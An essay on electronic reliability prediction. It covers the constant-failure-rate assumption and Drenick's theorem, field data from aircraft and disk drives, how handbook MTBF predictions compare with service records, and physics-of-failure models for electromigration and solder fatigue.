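Peter and colleagues trace the assumption of a constant failure rate to the early 1950s, when insurers were using the exponential law to model deaths. They cite a 1954 paper by Epstein and Sobel that reviewed these uses. Reliability engineers adopted the law because it made the calculations easy.

The exponential law also suited records of total failures and total hours, which give only an average rate. *Revisiting Drenick's failure law of complex equipment*, a 2014 review by Collins and Huzurbazar, calls the law the obvious choice for someone who has only that average, since it assumes the least beyond the average. This is a reason to use the law when nothing else is known, but it isn't evidence that parts follow it.

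The records of the 1950s did seem to show constant rates. *Assessment of FIDES Reliability Prediction Methodology* (Gaonkar, 2021) quotes Wong, one of the assumption's main critics, who later argued that accidents, botched repairs, poor records of operating time and equipment of mixed ages had made the failures look random. Electronics Cooling lists much the same causes and adds that early devices had several overlapping groups of early and wear-out failures, which together looked like a constant rate.

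Most of the items on Wong's list are errors, but the mixing of part ages is a real effect. Equipment that contains parts of every age can fail at a steady rate, even if each part wears out.

### Drenick's theorem

Suppose a system contains 1,000 parts that follow the Weibull law above and stops whenever one of them fails. A technician immediately replaces each failed part with a new one. The parts fail at different ages, so after a few rounds of replacement the system contains a mixture of old and new parts. It then fails about once every ten hours. The next failure almost always comes from a different part than the last, so the time since the last failure barely helps predict the next.

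Drenick proved a general version of this in 1960. Let λᵢ be the inverse of the mean life of part i, and let Λ be the sum of these rates over all n parts. As n grows, the chance that the next system failure comes within time t approaches

1 − exp(−Λt)

whatever the distribution of the parts' lives. Collins and Huzurbazar set out the conditions:

- The parts fail independently.
- Someone replaces each failed part with a new one, in negligible time.
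- The system has run long enough to reach a steady state.
- No single part contributes more than a negligible share of Λ.
- The chance that a new part fails almost at once is small enough. The Weibull, gamma and lognormal distributions all meet this condition.

Telephone engineers had studied the same problem earlier. An exchange receives calls from thousands of subscribers who each call rarely, and the combined stream is close to random regardless of their individual habits. Palm published a proof for this case in 1943.

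The theorem is exact only for an infinite number of parts, so Collins and Huzurbazar simulated smaller systems. With gamma-distributed lives, ten parts were enough to make the times between failures nearly exponential. A mixture of Weibull, gamma and lognormal lives needed more parts. They also simulated 1,000 pipe elements from a nuclear power plant, with lives that were not exponential, and found an exponential law plausible for the system as a whole. They judged these fits from plots, without a formal test.

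According to Collins and Huzurbazar, many supporters of the handbook rely on this result without mentioning it. The result means that adding part rates can be right for a system even when a constant rate is wrong for every part in it. But each rate has to be the inverse of the part's mean life, and a handbook rate may not be. An analyst who observed 1,000 of the Weibull parts for their first 1,000 hours would record about 0.7 failures per million part-hours, whereas the same parts have 100 in the steady state.

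### Where the conditions fail

New equipment is the most obvious exception. If all 1,000 parts are new, the chance that none has failed by time t is

[exp(−(t/11,198)³)]¹⁰⁰⁰ = exp(−(t/1,120)³)

The time to first failure still follows a Weibull distribution with shape 3, and its mean is 1,000 hours. Adding the parts' failure rates would predict a mean of ten hours. With more parts, the first failure comes sooner, but its timing never becomes exponential. The system's failure rate settles near one failure every ten hours only after about 20,000 hours, or more than two years of continuous running. *Renewal Model of Reliability for Series Systems* objects that equipment often does not last long enough to reach this steady state.

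The same distinction may explain a result that seems to contradict Drenick. Gaonkar cites Mortin and colleagues, who modelled a system of identical devices and found that the error from assuming a constant rate grew as they added devices. The error should grow this way when all the parts are new. For the Weibull parts here, adding the rates makes the predicted time to first failure too short by a factor of four with eight parts and by a factor of 100 with 1,000 parts.

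A part that fails much more often than the others also violates the conditions, because the system's failures then follow that part's pattern. The solder joints under a large chip carrier, which wear out, would have this effect on the example board. Repairs can also be a problem if a technician gets a failed part working again but leaves it as worn as before, though Collins and Huzurbazar leave open how much this matters.

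Backup units are a different case, because the system survives the first failure. Suppose a system needs only one of two identical units, each with a constant rate λ, and nobody repairs a unit that fails. The chance that the system survives to time t is 2exp(−λt) − exp(−2λt), which makes its failure rate

2λ(1 − exp(−λt)) / (2 − exp(−λt))

The pair's failure rate starts at zero and rises towards λ. Gaonkar cites Chiodo and Lauria for the conclusion that a redundant system never has a constant rate. Collins and Huzurbazar instead treat the pair as one element in a longer chain. The theorem can still apply to that chain, provided each failed pair is restored to new.

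### From the bathtub to the roller coaster

The bathtub curve limits the constant failure rate to the middle of a product's life, between early failures and wear-out. Gaonkar traces the shape to human mortality and to a life table from the late 17th century. The curve appealed to supporters of the constant rate because it could explain why the failure rate fell in some tests.

Peter and colleagues cite two studies from 1961 in which the failure rates of electronic systems fell with age, and report that supporters of the constant failure rate treated such results as anomalies. In 1971 Peck published semiconductor tests in which the rate fell for many thousands of hours. Supporters blamed "freaks" among the devices, and later described the whole period as extended infant mortality. Peter and colleagues also cite a 1979 paper by Bezat and Montague for the idea of "endless burn-in", in which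 early failures continue.

Prediction methods accordingly lengthened the early-failure period. Bellcore, which wrote the telephone industry's handbook, extended it to 10,000 hours, and the car industry's SAE extended it to 100,000. Because 100,000 hours is more than 11 years of non-stop driving, hardly any car would reach the flat part of the bathtub curve.

Wong attacked the bathtub curve itself in 1981, and some of its supporters replied that the data against it were fraudulent. Peter and colleagues, who cite a 1982 paper by Ryerson for this accusation, say those supporters offered no analysis to back it up. Their account relies heavily on McLinn, another critic of the constant rate, so it may be unfair to the supporters. Still, an accusation of fraud needs evidence, and later records from unrelated companies also show failure rates that change with age.

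In 1989 Wong and Lindstrom proposed a "roller coaster" curve, in which the failure rate has humps over time. Gaonkar attributes the humps to hidden defects and multiple failure mechanisms. For example, if 2% of boards have a weak joint that tends to crack at around 3,000 hours, the failure rate rises near that age and falls again once most of those boards have failed. The curve describes what happens reasonably well, but an engineer can't draw it in advance without knowing which flaws a product has and how many units have them.

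Gaonkar goes further and argues that modern electronics mostly show wear-out from the start. The thesis, supervised by two of the Peter critique's three authors, cites more than 55 case studies. Many found Weibull shape parameters well above 1, such as 2.9 to 17.4 for capacitors. But a lot of these studies tested one type of part, often under heat, vibration or corrosion. Such tests show that parts eventually wear out, but not that wear-out causes most failures in the first years of normal use.

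Field data from machining centres are more useful here. Yang and colleagues, also cited by Gaonkar, found shape parameters of 1.17 for the electrical system, 1.77 for the computer control system and 2 for the servo system. At 1.17, the failure rate doubles only when age increases 59-fold, so assuming a constant rate would cause little error. At 2, the failure rate is proportional to age.

### Aircraft parts

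The best-known field evidence against the bathtub curve comes from United Airlines. Nowlan and Heap published it in a 1978 aircraft maintenance study that sorted types of equipment by how their failure rates changed with age. According to ReliaMag's *The Six Failure Patterns*, the curves came from the airline's analyses over several years, and NASA dates the data to 1968. Accendo Reliability's *How To Manage Each Failure Pattern With An Effective Maintenance Strategy* gives the percentage for each pattern but describes these as shares of failures, when the study counted types of item.

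| How the failure rate changes with age | Share of items |
|---|---|
| Bathtub curve | 4% |
| Constant or slowly rising, then wear-out | 2% |
| Gradual rise with no clear wear-out age | 5% |
| Low when new, then a quick rise to a constant level | 7% |
| Constant throughout | 14% |
| Early failures, then constant or very slowly rising | 68% |

Gaonkar reasonably uses the 4% as evidence against the bathtub curve, but the thesis omits that 89% of the items settled at a constant or nearly constant failure rate. The study is therefore much better evidence against a universal wear-out age than against the constant rate. Replacing those 89% at a fixed age would not have improved reliability, and overhauls could have reduced it by bringing back early failures.

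Most of these items were complex and could fail in many ways. Simple ones, such as tyres, brake pads and compressor blades, did wear out. The chart also does not show how many items its percentages are based on.

### Disk drives

Disk drives provide much larger samples. *Disk failures in the real world* (Schroeder and Gibson, 2007) analysed seven sets of records covering about 100,000 drives at supercomputing sites and internet companies, and found no flat bottom to the curve. In one supercomputing cluster with about 3,400 drives, tracked for five years, replacement rates rose almost throughout. By the fourth and fifth years they were seven to ten times the rate implied by the manufacturers' data sheets.

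Schroeder and Gibson also tested whether replacements in this cluster came at random at a steady rate. If they had, fewer than one month in 400 would have had 20 or more replacements, but nearly a fifth of the months did. Another fifth had one or none, which would have happened in about three months out of 10,000 at a steady random rate.

The monthly counts for the second and third years alone were consistent with a constant rate. This is weak support, because replacements were rising during those years and 24 monthly counts may be too few to detect the rise. The failures weren't independent either. Even within a single year, the number of replacements in one period was strongly correlated with the number in the previous period, with coefficients of 0.4 to 0.8. Schroeder and Gibson point out that drives in the same room share its temperature, so overheating puts all of them at risk.

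These records count replacements, and customers sometimes replace healthy drives. One manufacturer found nothing wrong with 43% of the drives that customers returned. The cluster's drives also went into service at about the same time, so they never reached the mixture of ages that Drenick's theorem requires.

Backblaze, a cloud storage company, has published records of its drives since 2013. In October 2025, Backblaze's *Are Hard Drives Getting Better?* compared failure rates by age at three dates.

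| Year of analysis | Drives (approximate) | Highest annual failure rate | Age at the highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 35,000 | 13.73% | 3 years 3 months |
| 2021 | 207,000 | 14.24% | 7 years 9 months |
| 2025 | 317,000 | 4.25% | 10 years 3 months |

In the 2025 analysis, drives in their first year failed at an annual rate of about 1.3%. Backblaze describes the rate as fairly even for most of a drive's life, with a steep rise near the end. This pattern resembles a bathtub curve without the early failures, and it fits a constant failure rate much better than the 2007 results do.

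Part of the difference may come from how Backblaze manages its drives. It retires some that still work, so they leave the records without failing. It also buys in bulk, and failure rates differ widely between models. Only models that have been in service for ten years can contribute to the rate at that age, so if the company had already removed its worst models, the failure rate at the older end of the curve would be too low.

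Backblaze's *Drive Stats for 2025* reports an average annualized failure rate of 1.36% for the whole of 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Cloud storage company releases its 2025 hard drive reliability report* bases this rate on 4,317 failures among 344,196 drives over 115.6 million drive-days. The rate is equivalent to an MTBF of about 73 years, although the ten-year-old drives in the earlier analysis were already failing at three times the average rate.

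### When a constant rate is close enough

Whether a constant rate is good enough depends on the decision. The average failure rate of a fleet like Backblaze's is enough to estimate how many drives will fail next month, and so how many spares to order, as long as the mix of ages and models changes slowly. It would be a poor basis for deciding when to replace the oldest drives, or for budgeting in a data centre that bought all its drives in the same year.

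For a single type of part, a constant rate can be reasonable between the early failures and wear-out. Suppose the true rate rises steadily and doubles over the years that matter. Using the average as the constant rate gives a figure that is 50% too high at the start and 25% too low at the end. That error could be acceptable for many maintenance budgets, but it might be too large for a safety case that depends on the final year.

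An owner can check whether the failure rate stays constant with age by grouping failures by the part's age and dividing the number in each group by the hours that parts ran at that age. This requires the installation date of every part, including those that haven't failed. MIL-HDBK-217 doesn't give the ages of the parts behind its rates, so someone with only the handbook can't make this check.

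## Handbook predictions compared with failures in the field

The simplest check on a prediction is to divide the MTBF the equipment achieves by the MTBF the handbook predicted. A ratio above 1 means the equipment did better than predicted. Few of these checks are public, partly because they take so much work (Derr, 1985, *Reliability Prediction of Automotive Electronics*). The published ratios range from less than 0.01 to more than 50.

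### Air Force ground equipment in the 1960s

*Reliability Prediction and Demonstration for Ground Electronic Equipment* (Bellinger, Pittler and Shelton, 1968) is one of the oldest and more careful comparisons. It compares predictions with service records for 34 pieces of ground equipment, including receivers, displays and computers. Some of the equipment used vacuum tubes, and some used early integrated circuits. Working at TRW under contract to the Air Force's Rome laboratory, Bellinger, Pittler and Shelton made new predictions for each piece with MIL-HDBK-217A and with the laboratory's own *Reliability Notebook*, revised in 1967.

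The ratios ranged from 0.06 to 26.5 when the predictions used the *Notebook* and assumed good-quality parts. Twelve of the 34 pieces of equipment came within about a factor of two of the prediction. Thirteen ran more than twice as long between failures as predicted, and nine ran half as long or less. Predictions from MIL-HDBK-217A were more pessimistic, and several pieces ran more than 50 times as long between failures as it predicted.

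The predictions correlated much better with observed MTBFs for digital equipment than for analog equipment. The *Notebook*'s correlations were 0.96 for the 14 digital pieces and only 0.27 for the 20 analog ones. For MIL-HDBK-217A, they were 0.60 and 0.19. Bellinger and colleagues suggest that design accounts for some of the difference. A digital circuit is always in one of two states and needs little power, whereas an analog circuit works over a continuous range and can also fail by drifting. The 0.96 is probably inflated, because one digital unit had an observed MTBF of about 345,000 hours, more than four times that of any other, and a single extreme point can produce a high correlation almost by itself.

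Across all the equipment, the methods' predictions correlated with each other at about 0.9, far more strongly than any of them correlated with the service records. Agreement between two handbooks is therefore weak evidence that either is accurate.

Bellinger and colleagues also checked predictions that contractors had made early in development for 26 types of equipment, using field records that ended in 1965. Seventeen of the 26 types failed less than half as often as predicted. Four high-power transmitters failed two to three times as often as predicted, mainly because of their power tubes, and a camera projector failed about 14 times as often. Dividing the predicted failure rates for the other 21 types by four would have brought 17 of them within a factor of two of the field rates. An error this regular is easy to correct once measured, but the analysts chose the divisor to fit these same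 21 types, so it might not have worked as well on later types.

### Cars, computers and airliners

Derr compared predictions from MIL-HDBK-217D with field results for eight electronic modules used in cars. The predictions ranged from 39% too low to 107% too high, and were typically about 24% too high. All were within roughly a factor of two of the field results, the closest agreement of any study here. Derr could not tell whether the error came from the handbook or from the field data.

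Tandem Computers, which made fault-tolerant machines, had used handbook calculations for years. In 1991 and 1992 it collected data on its products to see how far off those calculations were. Wood and Elerath (1994), in *A comparison of predicted MTBFs to field and test data*, describe the handbook figures as "very conservative compared to field data". Pandian and colleagues give the ratio of field to predicted MTBF as 1.5 to 5. The ratio was 2 for hard disks, 2.5 for processor boards, 3.5 for power supplies and 5 for memory boards, all against predictions from Bellcore's handbook.

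These product figures come from a table by Peter and colleagues. In their text, they describe Tandem's measured MTBFs as "considerably lower" than the predictions, but the table shows them two to five times higher. Wood and Elerath's own summary confirms the table.

The text is also wrong about Hergatt's 1991 study of commercial computers, where it puts the MTBFs of office workstations and PC servers three orders of magnitude above the predictions. The table gives 92,000 hours against a predicted 7,800 for the workstations and 15,600 against 2,070 for the servers, ratios of 11.8 and 7.5. The table is almost certainly right here too, because a thousandfold difference would give a PC server of that period an MTBF of more than two million hours, or over 230 years. Anyone who cites the appendix's text would reverse the direction of the prediction error in the first case and overstate its size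 about a hundredfold in the second.

Peter and colleagues also collected results for seven aircraft units, mostly from work by Leonard and Pecht around 1991.

| Unit | Predicted MTBF (hours) | Measured MTBF (hours) | Measured divided by predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio selector | 12,400 | 6,706 | 0.54 |
| Bleed air control | 44,000 | 28,261 | 0.64 |
| PW2000 engine control | 10,889 | 42,000 | 3.9 |
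| JT9D engine control | 8,000 | 32,000 | 4.0 |
| Spoiler control | 8,800 | 62,979 | 7.2 |
| Processor board | 20,450 | 243,902 | 11.9 |
| Yaw damper | 4,600 | 55,993 | 12.2 |

Five of the seven units failed less often than predicted, but no single correction factor would fix all the predictions. Dividing every predicted failure rate by four would make the predictions for the two engine controls almost exact, but the audio selector's would be too optimistic by a factor of more than seven. The predicted ranking was also wrong, since the bleed air control had the highest predicted MTBF but the second-lowest measured one.

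### Nine radios and an Army survey

In 1987 the US Army tested radios from nine vendors as candidates for SINCGARS, its programme for a new combat radio. The vendors offered existing designs and used MIL-HDBK-217 to predict the MTBF of each. *Comparison of Electronics-Reliability Assessment Approaches* (Cushing, Mortin and colleagues, 1993) compares the handbook with physics of failure, and Peter and colleagues attribute the test results below to Cushing's group. Rank 1 is the lowest MTBF and rank 9 the highest.

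| Vendor | Predicted MTBF (hours) | Observed MTBF (hours) | Observed divided by predicted | Rank by prediction | Rank by test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 811 | 98 | 0.12 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 1,269 | 74 | 0.06 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 1,845 | 2,174 | 1.18 | 3 | 7 |
| D | 2,000 | 624 | 0.31 | 4.5 | 5 |
| E | 2,000 | 51 | 0.03 | 4.5 | 1 |
| F | 2,304 | 6,903 | 3.00 | 6 | 9 |
| G | 2,450 | 472 | 0.19 | 7 | 4 |
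| H | 2,840 | 1,160 | 0.41 | 8 | 6 |
| I | 3,080 | 3,612 | 1.17 | 9 | 8 |

Six of the nine radios fell short of their predictions. The highest prediction was less than four times the lowest, while the highest test result was 135 times the lowest. Vendors D and E predicted the same 2,000 hours, but D's radio ran twelve times as long between failures as E's.

A prediction that is wrong in absolute terms could still put the radios in the right order. Spearman's rank correlation measures this. It is 1 if the two orders match exactly, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. If d is the difference between a radio's two ranks and n is the number of radios, then

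ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The squared differences add up to 55.5, so ρ = 1 − 333/720, or 0.54. (Correcting for the tie between D and E doesn't change the second decimal.) With nine pairs, the coefficient has to reach 0.70 to be significant at the 5% level, so this correlation could easily be due to chance.

Peter and colleagues conclude from the table that the predictions do not rank the vendors accurately. That is fair, but the table does not show that the predictions were worthless. If we compare the radios in pairs and leave out the one tie, the radio with the higher prediction also did better in the test in 24 of 35 cases. Nine radios are too few to distinguish a modest ability to rank designs from none. The observed figures are also uncertain, because a radio with an MTBF of 6,903 hours may have failed only a few times during the test.

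*Reliability Predictions* (Jais, Werner and Das, 2013) covers a wider range of military equipment, including communications equipment, missile launchers, ground systems and aviation trainers. The Army's systems analysis agency, where Jais and Werner worked, asked organizations across the Department of Defense for predicted MTBFs and for the MTBFs that the same systems had demonstrated in tests or in service. The analysts kept only predictions made purely with MIL-HDBK-217 or its descendants.

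Peter and colleagues report that the predicted MTBF was between 1.2 and 218 times the demonstrated one, so every system in the comparison did worse than predicted. At a ratio of 218, a system with a predicted MTBF of 2,180 hours would fail every ten hours on average. Jais and colleagues also calculated a rank correlation and found that the predictions could not support comparisons between systems.

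### Different handbooks, different answers

In 1999 Jones and Hayes used several handbooks to predict failures of a circuit board from telecommunications equipment. According to Pandian and colleagues, the board had 149 components of 18 types, and the field data came from a collection at Loughborough University in England. Every handbook predicted more failures than the board had in service. The predictions also differed significantly from each other, although they were based on the same parts list.

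Peter and colleagues cite a similar result from 2013 for cooling fans and their control systems. The error was 469% to 663% with MIL-HDBK-217, and 70% to 300% with Telcordia SR-332, the successor to Bellcore's handbook. When two handbooks give such different predictions for the same product, an engineer can tell without field data that at least one must be badly wrong.

The choice of inputs can matter as much as the choice of handbook. In the Air Force study, one control unit had a ratio of 3.8 if the analysts assumed high-grade parts and 36 if they assumed low-grade ones. Pandian and colleagues describe a later example in which Brown, an engineer at Northrop Grumman, compared MIL-HDBK-217 predictions with 300,000 operating hours of data on plastic-packaged parts in an airborne radar. As Brown raised the quality factor from 0.25, for the best grade, to 10, for commercial parts, the prediction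 went from too optimistic to too pessimistic.

Pandian and colleagues conclude that the quality factor is arbitrary and open to manipulation because there is no standard way to choose it. The handbook's rules allow less freedom than this suggests, but in practice the choice was fairly open because most companies used their own adjustments.

### Why the errors go in both directions

Commercial products are often more reliable than predicted, but results for military equipment are mixed. The systems in the Army survey and most of the SINCGARS radios were less reliable than predicted, while most of the Air Force's equipment in the 1960s was more reliable than the contractors had predicted. Two more recent military systems, made by the Turkish company ASELSAN, also exceeded their predictions. *MTBF Analysis of Systems in Defense Industry* (Karaköse, Çağlar and colleagues, 2024) reports that one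 had a predicted MTBF of 3,208 hours and achieved 14,452, and the other had a predicted MTBF of 10,806 hours and achieved 19,998. These figures cover 340 failures between 2018 and 2023, in equipment that ran around the clock in harsh conditions.

A better explanation is that handbook predictions contain two errors with opposite effects. The failure rates for parts are often too high, because parts improve faster than the handbook is updated. For example, Pandian and colleagues report that one of MIL-HDBK-217F's factors for a common type of memory chip was one-twentieth of its value in the previous edition. The handbook also leaves out most failures that do not start in a part, such as those caused by design faults and poor maintenance.

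Suppose a handbook predicts 100 failures per million hours for a product, but the parts cause only 25. If other causes add 15, the product fails 40 times per million hours and its MTBF is 2.5 times the predicted value. If other causes add 400, the handbook's prediction is unchanged, but the MTBF is less than a quarter of the predicted value.

Bellinger and colleagues noticed this effect in their field records, which included failures from design faults, worn-out parts and changes in maintenance. The prediction methods did not cover most of these failures, yet most of the equipment failed less often than predicted. Removing those failures would have made the predictions look even less accurate.

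The number of failures from other causes depends heavily on how mature the product is. In the Air Force's comparison of contractors' predictions, the equipment had run for about 8,000 to 10,000 hours before the records began, so engineers had time to find and fix many of the early problems. Tandem's data came from products that customers were already using. But the Army survey included results from tests, where new systems still have faults that their makers have not corrected. Pandian and colleagues also report that about half of 52 major US defence systems assessed between 2006 and 2011 missed their reliability requirements, so the low results were not due only to inflated predictions. Maturity explains the SINCGARS results less well, because the vendors offered existing designs, though some may not have faced Army test conditions before.

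Contracts may also have raised the MTBFs predicted for military equipment. A bidder gains from a high prediction and may not face the consequences until years after winning the contract. Tandem, by contrast, used its predictions to plan service work it would have to pay for, so it had reason to prefer a cautious figure. Even if every bidder is honest, a buyer who favours high predictions will tend to pick suppliers whose errors happen to be optimistic. None of these studies measured the size of either effect, and optimism didn't always make a prediction worse. In the Air Force study, the contractors' original predictions were mostly closer to the field results than new ones made with MIL-HDBK-217A, because the handbook was so pessimistic.

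#### Counting failures

The observed MTBF depends on what people count as a failure. Bellinger and colleagues counted only failures that interrupted the equipment's operation and excluded those with an outside cause, such as a power cut. A maintenance depot that counts every unit sent in for repair will get a lower MTBF for the same equipment, because some of those units turn out to have no fault. If 43% of returned units have no fault, as one disk-drive manufacturer found, the true MTBF is 1.75 times the one calculated from all returns.

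Returns with no fault found could therefore account for the poor results of the audio selector and the bleed air control. They cannot account for the worst of the military results, because more than 99.5% of the reported failures would have to be false alarms to explain a prediction 218 times too high. They also cannot explain why commercial products failed less often than predicted, because removing these returns from the count would raise the observed MTBF further. Failures that customers never report inflate the observed MTBF and could make some commercial products look more reliable than they are.

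Reliabilityweb calls comparisons between predicted and operational MTBF misleading, because the operational figure also reflects how people use and maintain the equipment. These factors do cause much of the prediction error. But an Army that has to keep radios working needs the operational figure, and without comparing a prediction with that figure, nobody can tell whether the prediction was any good.

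#### Which results get published

Manufacturers have an incentive to publish field results when their products last longer than predicted but not when they fail sooner, so commercial results are likely to look better than they should. Critics of the handbook also had reasons to be selective about the results they reported. Peter and colleagues wanted it cancelled, and the Army had banned it long before Army analysts published their survey.

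The 1968 study is less open to this problem because the Air Force's contractor chose equipment that had a parts list, an existing prediction and usable failure records, without regard to how well the prediction had turned out. Its results are the most mixed of the larger samples, with roughly a third of the equipment close to the prediction, somewhat more than a third well above it and a quarter well below. They are probably closer to what a typical handbook user could have expected at the time than the Army's or Tandem's results.

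### Field tests of physics of failure

Critics of the handbook usually recommend physics of failure in its place, so physics-of-failure predictions should also be compared with failures in the field. None of the comparisons above does this. Peter and colleagues call the physical approach "scientifically superior", but the field results they present are all for handbook predictions. Modelling the actual causes of failure is a good reason to expect better predictions, but it does not show how accurate they are.

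Pandian and colleagues describe one test of physical models on real hardware. In a project that began in 2004 with money from the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency and the Navy's aviation command, engineers deliberately cracked a gear from an H-60 helicopter. They combined a physical model of the damage with measurements from the running system. Adding the measurements improved their estimates of the gear's condition and helped them predict its failure over a range of loads.

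This was a much easier problem than predicting failures from a handbook. The engineers already knew the failure mechanism and where it would act, and they could update their estimate as the gear ran. A handbook user has to predict failures from every cause in a whole piece of equipment before it has run. A comparable test of physics of failure would record predictions for complete products before they entered service, then compare those predictions with all the products' failures, including those from mechanisms that the engineers had not thought to model.

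## Physical models of electronic failure: electromigration, solder fatigue and others

A physics-of-failure engineer identifies the places where a product could break, then works out what would break each one and how long that would take. This analysis has a partly different purpose from a handbook prediction. The first aims listed in SAE International's *Guide for Reliability Analysis Using the Physics-of-Failure Process* (2018) are to design reliability in from the start and to eliminate failures before testing. A designer who knows that a solder joint will crack after six years can move or replace the part, and may never need a failure rate for the whole product.

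### From loads to a ranked list of weak points

The procedure has six steps:

1. List the loads the product will meet, such as heat, temperature swings, vibration, humidity, voltage and current.
2. Find the sites where these loads could do damage, and the failure mechanism at each site.
3. Choose a model for each mechanism that gives life as a function of the loads.
4. Enter the dimensions and material properties, including how much they vary from unit to unit.
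5. Calculate a distribution of times to failure for each site.
6. Rank the sites.

The list of loads has to include those that occur before the customer first switches the product on. Another article in Electronics Cooling describes a European project that recorded conditions in a game console and a household refrigerator. It concluded that stresses from assembly, testing and shipping could significantly affect how long the parts lasted.

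A computer can produce a distribution of lifetimes instead of a single value by drawing the conductor width, temperature and other inputs at random from their likely ranges, calculating the life, and repeating this thousands of times. The ranking usually depends on other factors as well as life. In the method Electronics Cooling describes, these include how severe a failure would be and how easily it could be detected in advance.

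The *NASA Methodology for Physics of Failure-Based Reliability Assessments Handbook* (Lindsey, 2024) warns that no single model can be assumed to cover every way an item might fail. The models for different mechanisms also differ considerably in how much physics they contain.

### Electromigration

The metal in a chip's conductors consists of small crystals, called grains, in which charged atoms sit in a regular pattern and electrons move freely between them. The atoms vibrate up to about 10¹² times a second, and very rarely one jumps into a neighbouring gap in the pattern. When no current flows, the jumps go in all directions, so the metal as a whole stays where it is.

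When a current flows, electrons collide with the atoms and pass on some of their momentum. This gives the atoms a steady push in the direction of electron flow, which engineers call the electron wind. The electric field also pulls on the charged atoms directly, but Lindsey notes that this force is usually much weaker. The metal drifts because the electron wind makes atoms slightly more likely to jump with the electron flow than against it, though the push is far too small to tear an atom loose.

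The drift causes damage only where the number of atoms arriving differs from the number leaving. These imbalances arise because atoms move much faster along the boundaries between grains than through the grains. A void grows where more atoms leave than arrive, until the conductor breaks and causes an open circuit. Where atoms accumulate, the metal can push out sideways until it touches the next conductor, causing a short circuit.

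Black's equation gives the median life of a conductor:

life = A × j^(−n) × exp(E/kT)

Here j is the current density (the current divided by the conductor's cross-sectional area), and A, n and E are constants for a particular metal and geometry. The temperature term is the Arrhenius term. Its exponent must be positive in a formula for lifetime, but Lindsey prints it with a minus sign, which would make hot conductors last longer than cool ones.

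Suppose n is 2 and E is 0.7 electronvolts. Halving the current density lengthens life by a factor of 2², or 4. Running the conductor at 85 °C instead of 125 °C lengthens it by

exp[(0.7/k)(1/358.15 − 1/398.15)] = 9.8

The two changes together multiply median life by about 39, so a conductor with a median life of six months would last nearly 20 years. This result depends heavily on the constants. The factor would be only 20 if n were 1, and 75 if E were 0.9 with n still 2. All three constants in Black's equation come from fitting the results of tests at high current and temperature, although Lindsey classes the equation as a deterministic method, based on theory.

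#### Why the median is not enough

Electromigration was a common cause of failure when integrated circuits came into wide use in the early 1960s. According to Lindsey, most designers had learned by the mid-1970s to make conductors large enough for a nominal median life of ten years at the design current and temperature.

A chip with many conductors is likely to lose one well before their median life of ten years. Suppose that it has 1,000 conductors, that they fail independently, and that the natural logarithms of their lives follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5. The chip then has an even chance of losing its first conductor within about two years, or within nearly four years if the standard deviation is 0.3. A prediction for the chip therefore needs the spread as well as the median, and the spread is harder to measure because it depends on the few conductors that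 fail first.

Lindsey attributes the electromigration failures that have continued since the 1970s to design mistakes and manufacturing errors. In 2008, electromigration in the power conductors of a microcontroller disabled one side of the unit that handled commands and data for the Hubble Space Telescope's instruments. Engineers identified the cause after the unit came back from orbit. A calculation based on the design dimensions can't predict a failure caused by a conductor that the factory made too thin.

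Shrinking chips have made electromigration important again. Lindsey expected median lives to fall below five years by the mid-2020s, which would be a serious problem for spacecraft on missions of five years or more. Lindsey based this forecast on trends in chip technology, and the handbook gives no count of field failures to support it. Chip designers can also counter the problem by limiting the current density, as they did in the 1970s.

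### Solder fatigue

Most materials expand when they warm. A length L of material grows by L × α × ΔT, where ΔT is the rise in temperature and α is the material's coefficient of thermal expansion. A ceramic part expands less than the circuit board beneath it, so the solder between them deforms each time the equipment warms or cools.

Suppose a ceramic chip resistor 6 mm long is soldered to a circuit board at each end, and the board expands by 10 parts per million per °C more than the resistor does. A temperature swing of 100 °C then moves each end of the resistor 3 micrometres relative to the board. If the solder under the resistor is 50 micrometres thick, the shear strain is 6%, enough to deform the solder permanently. Repeated swings start a crack and then extend it across the joint.

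A designer can also use the calculation to find ways to reduce the strain. ESCIES, an information site on components for European spacecraft, reports solder cracks under several sizes of chip resistor and recommends mounting the resistors higher above the board. Doubling the solder's thickness to 100 micrometres would halve the strain, though ESCIES adds that this may not be enough.

On a large chip package, the corner joints are farthest from the centre and so stretch the most. They are also the most vulnerable when the product is dropped, according to lecture notes from IEEE Toronto (2026).

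#### The Coffin-Manson law

In the 1950s, Coffin and Manson found that the number of cycles a metal survives falls as a power of the strain in each cycle. If N is the number of cycles to failure and C and m are constants of the material, then in simplified form

N = C × (strain)^(−m)

The strain in a solder joint is roughly proportional to the temperature swing, so one cycle of a harsh test stands for

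(ΔT in the test / ΔT in use)^m

cycles in service. Lindsey gives typical values of m:

| Type of failure | m | Gain in life from halving the swing |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue of ductile metal, such as solder | 1 to 3 | 2 to 8 times |
| Common chip alloys and metal compounds | 3 to 5 | 8 to 32 times |
| Brittle fracture, as in ceramics | 6 to 8 | 64 to 256 times |

These differences can change which site fails first. Suppose that in a test with 100 °C swings, a ceramic part cracks after 1,000 cycles and its solder joint would crack after 2,000. In service, the swings are 40 °C. With m equal to 7 for the ceramic and 2 for the solder, the ceramic lasts about 610,000 cycles and the solder 12,500. An engineer who fixed only the ceramic because it failed first in the test would not have fixed the solder joint, which fails first in service.

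#### From a test chamber to daily use

The simplified Coffin-Manson law ignores how fast the temperature cycles and how hot the solder gets. Norris and Landzberg added both in 1969:

acceleration factor = (ΔT_test/ΔT_use)^a × (f_use/f_test)^b × exp[c(1/T_use − 1/T_test)]

Here f is the number of cycles per day and T is the peak temperature in kelvin. For lead-free solder, Lindsey gives a = 1.9, b = 0.33 and c = 1,414. Suppose a board cycles between 0 and 100 °C once an hour in a test chamber, and between 20 and 60 °C once a day in service.

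| Difference | Test | Use | Effect on the acceleration factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature swing | 100 °C | 40 °C | × 5.70 |
| Cycles per day | 24 | 1 | × 0.35 |
| Peak temperature | 100 °C | 60 °C | × 1.58 |
| All three | | | 3.15 |

A joint that survives 2,000 test cycles over 12 weeks should therefore survive about 6,300 daily cycles, or 17 years. Accounting for only the temperature swing would give an estimate of 31 years. The 17-year estimate is lower mainly because the slow daily cycle gives the solder more time to creep (deform gradually under a steady load), so each cycle does more damage.

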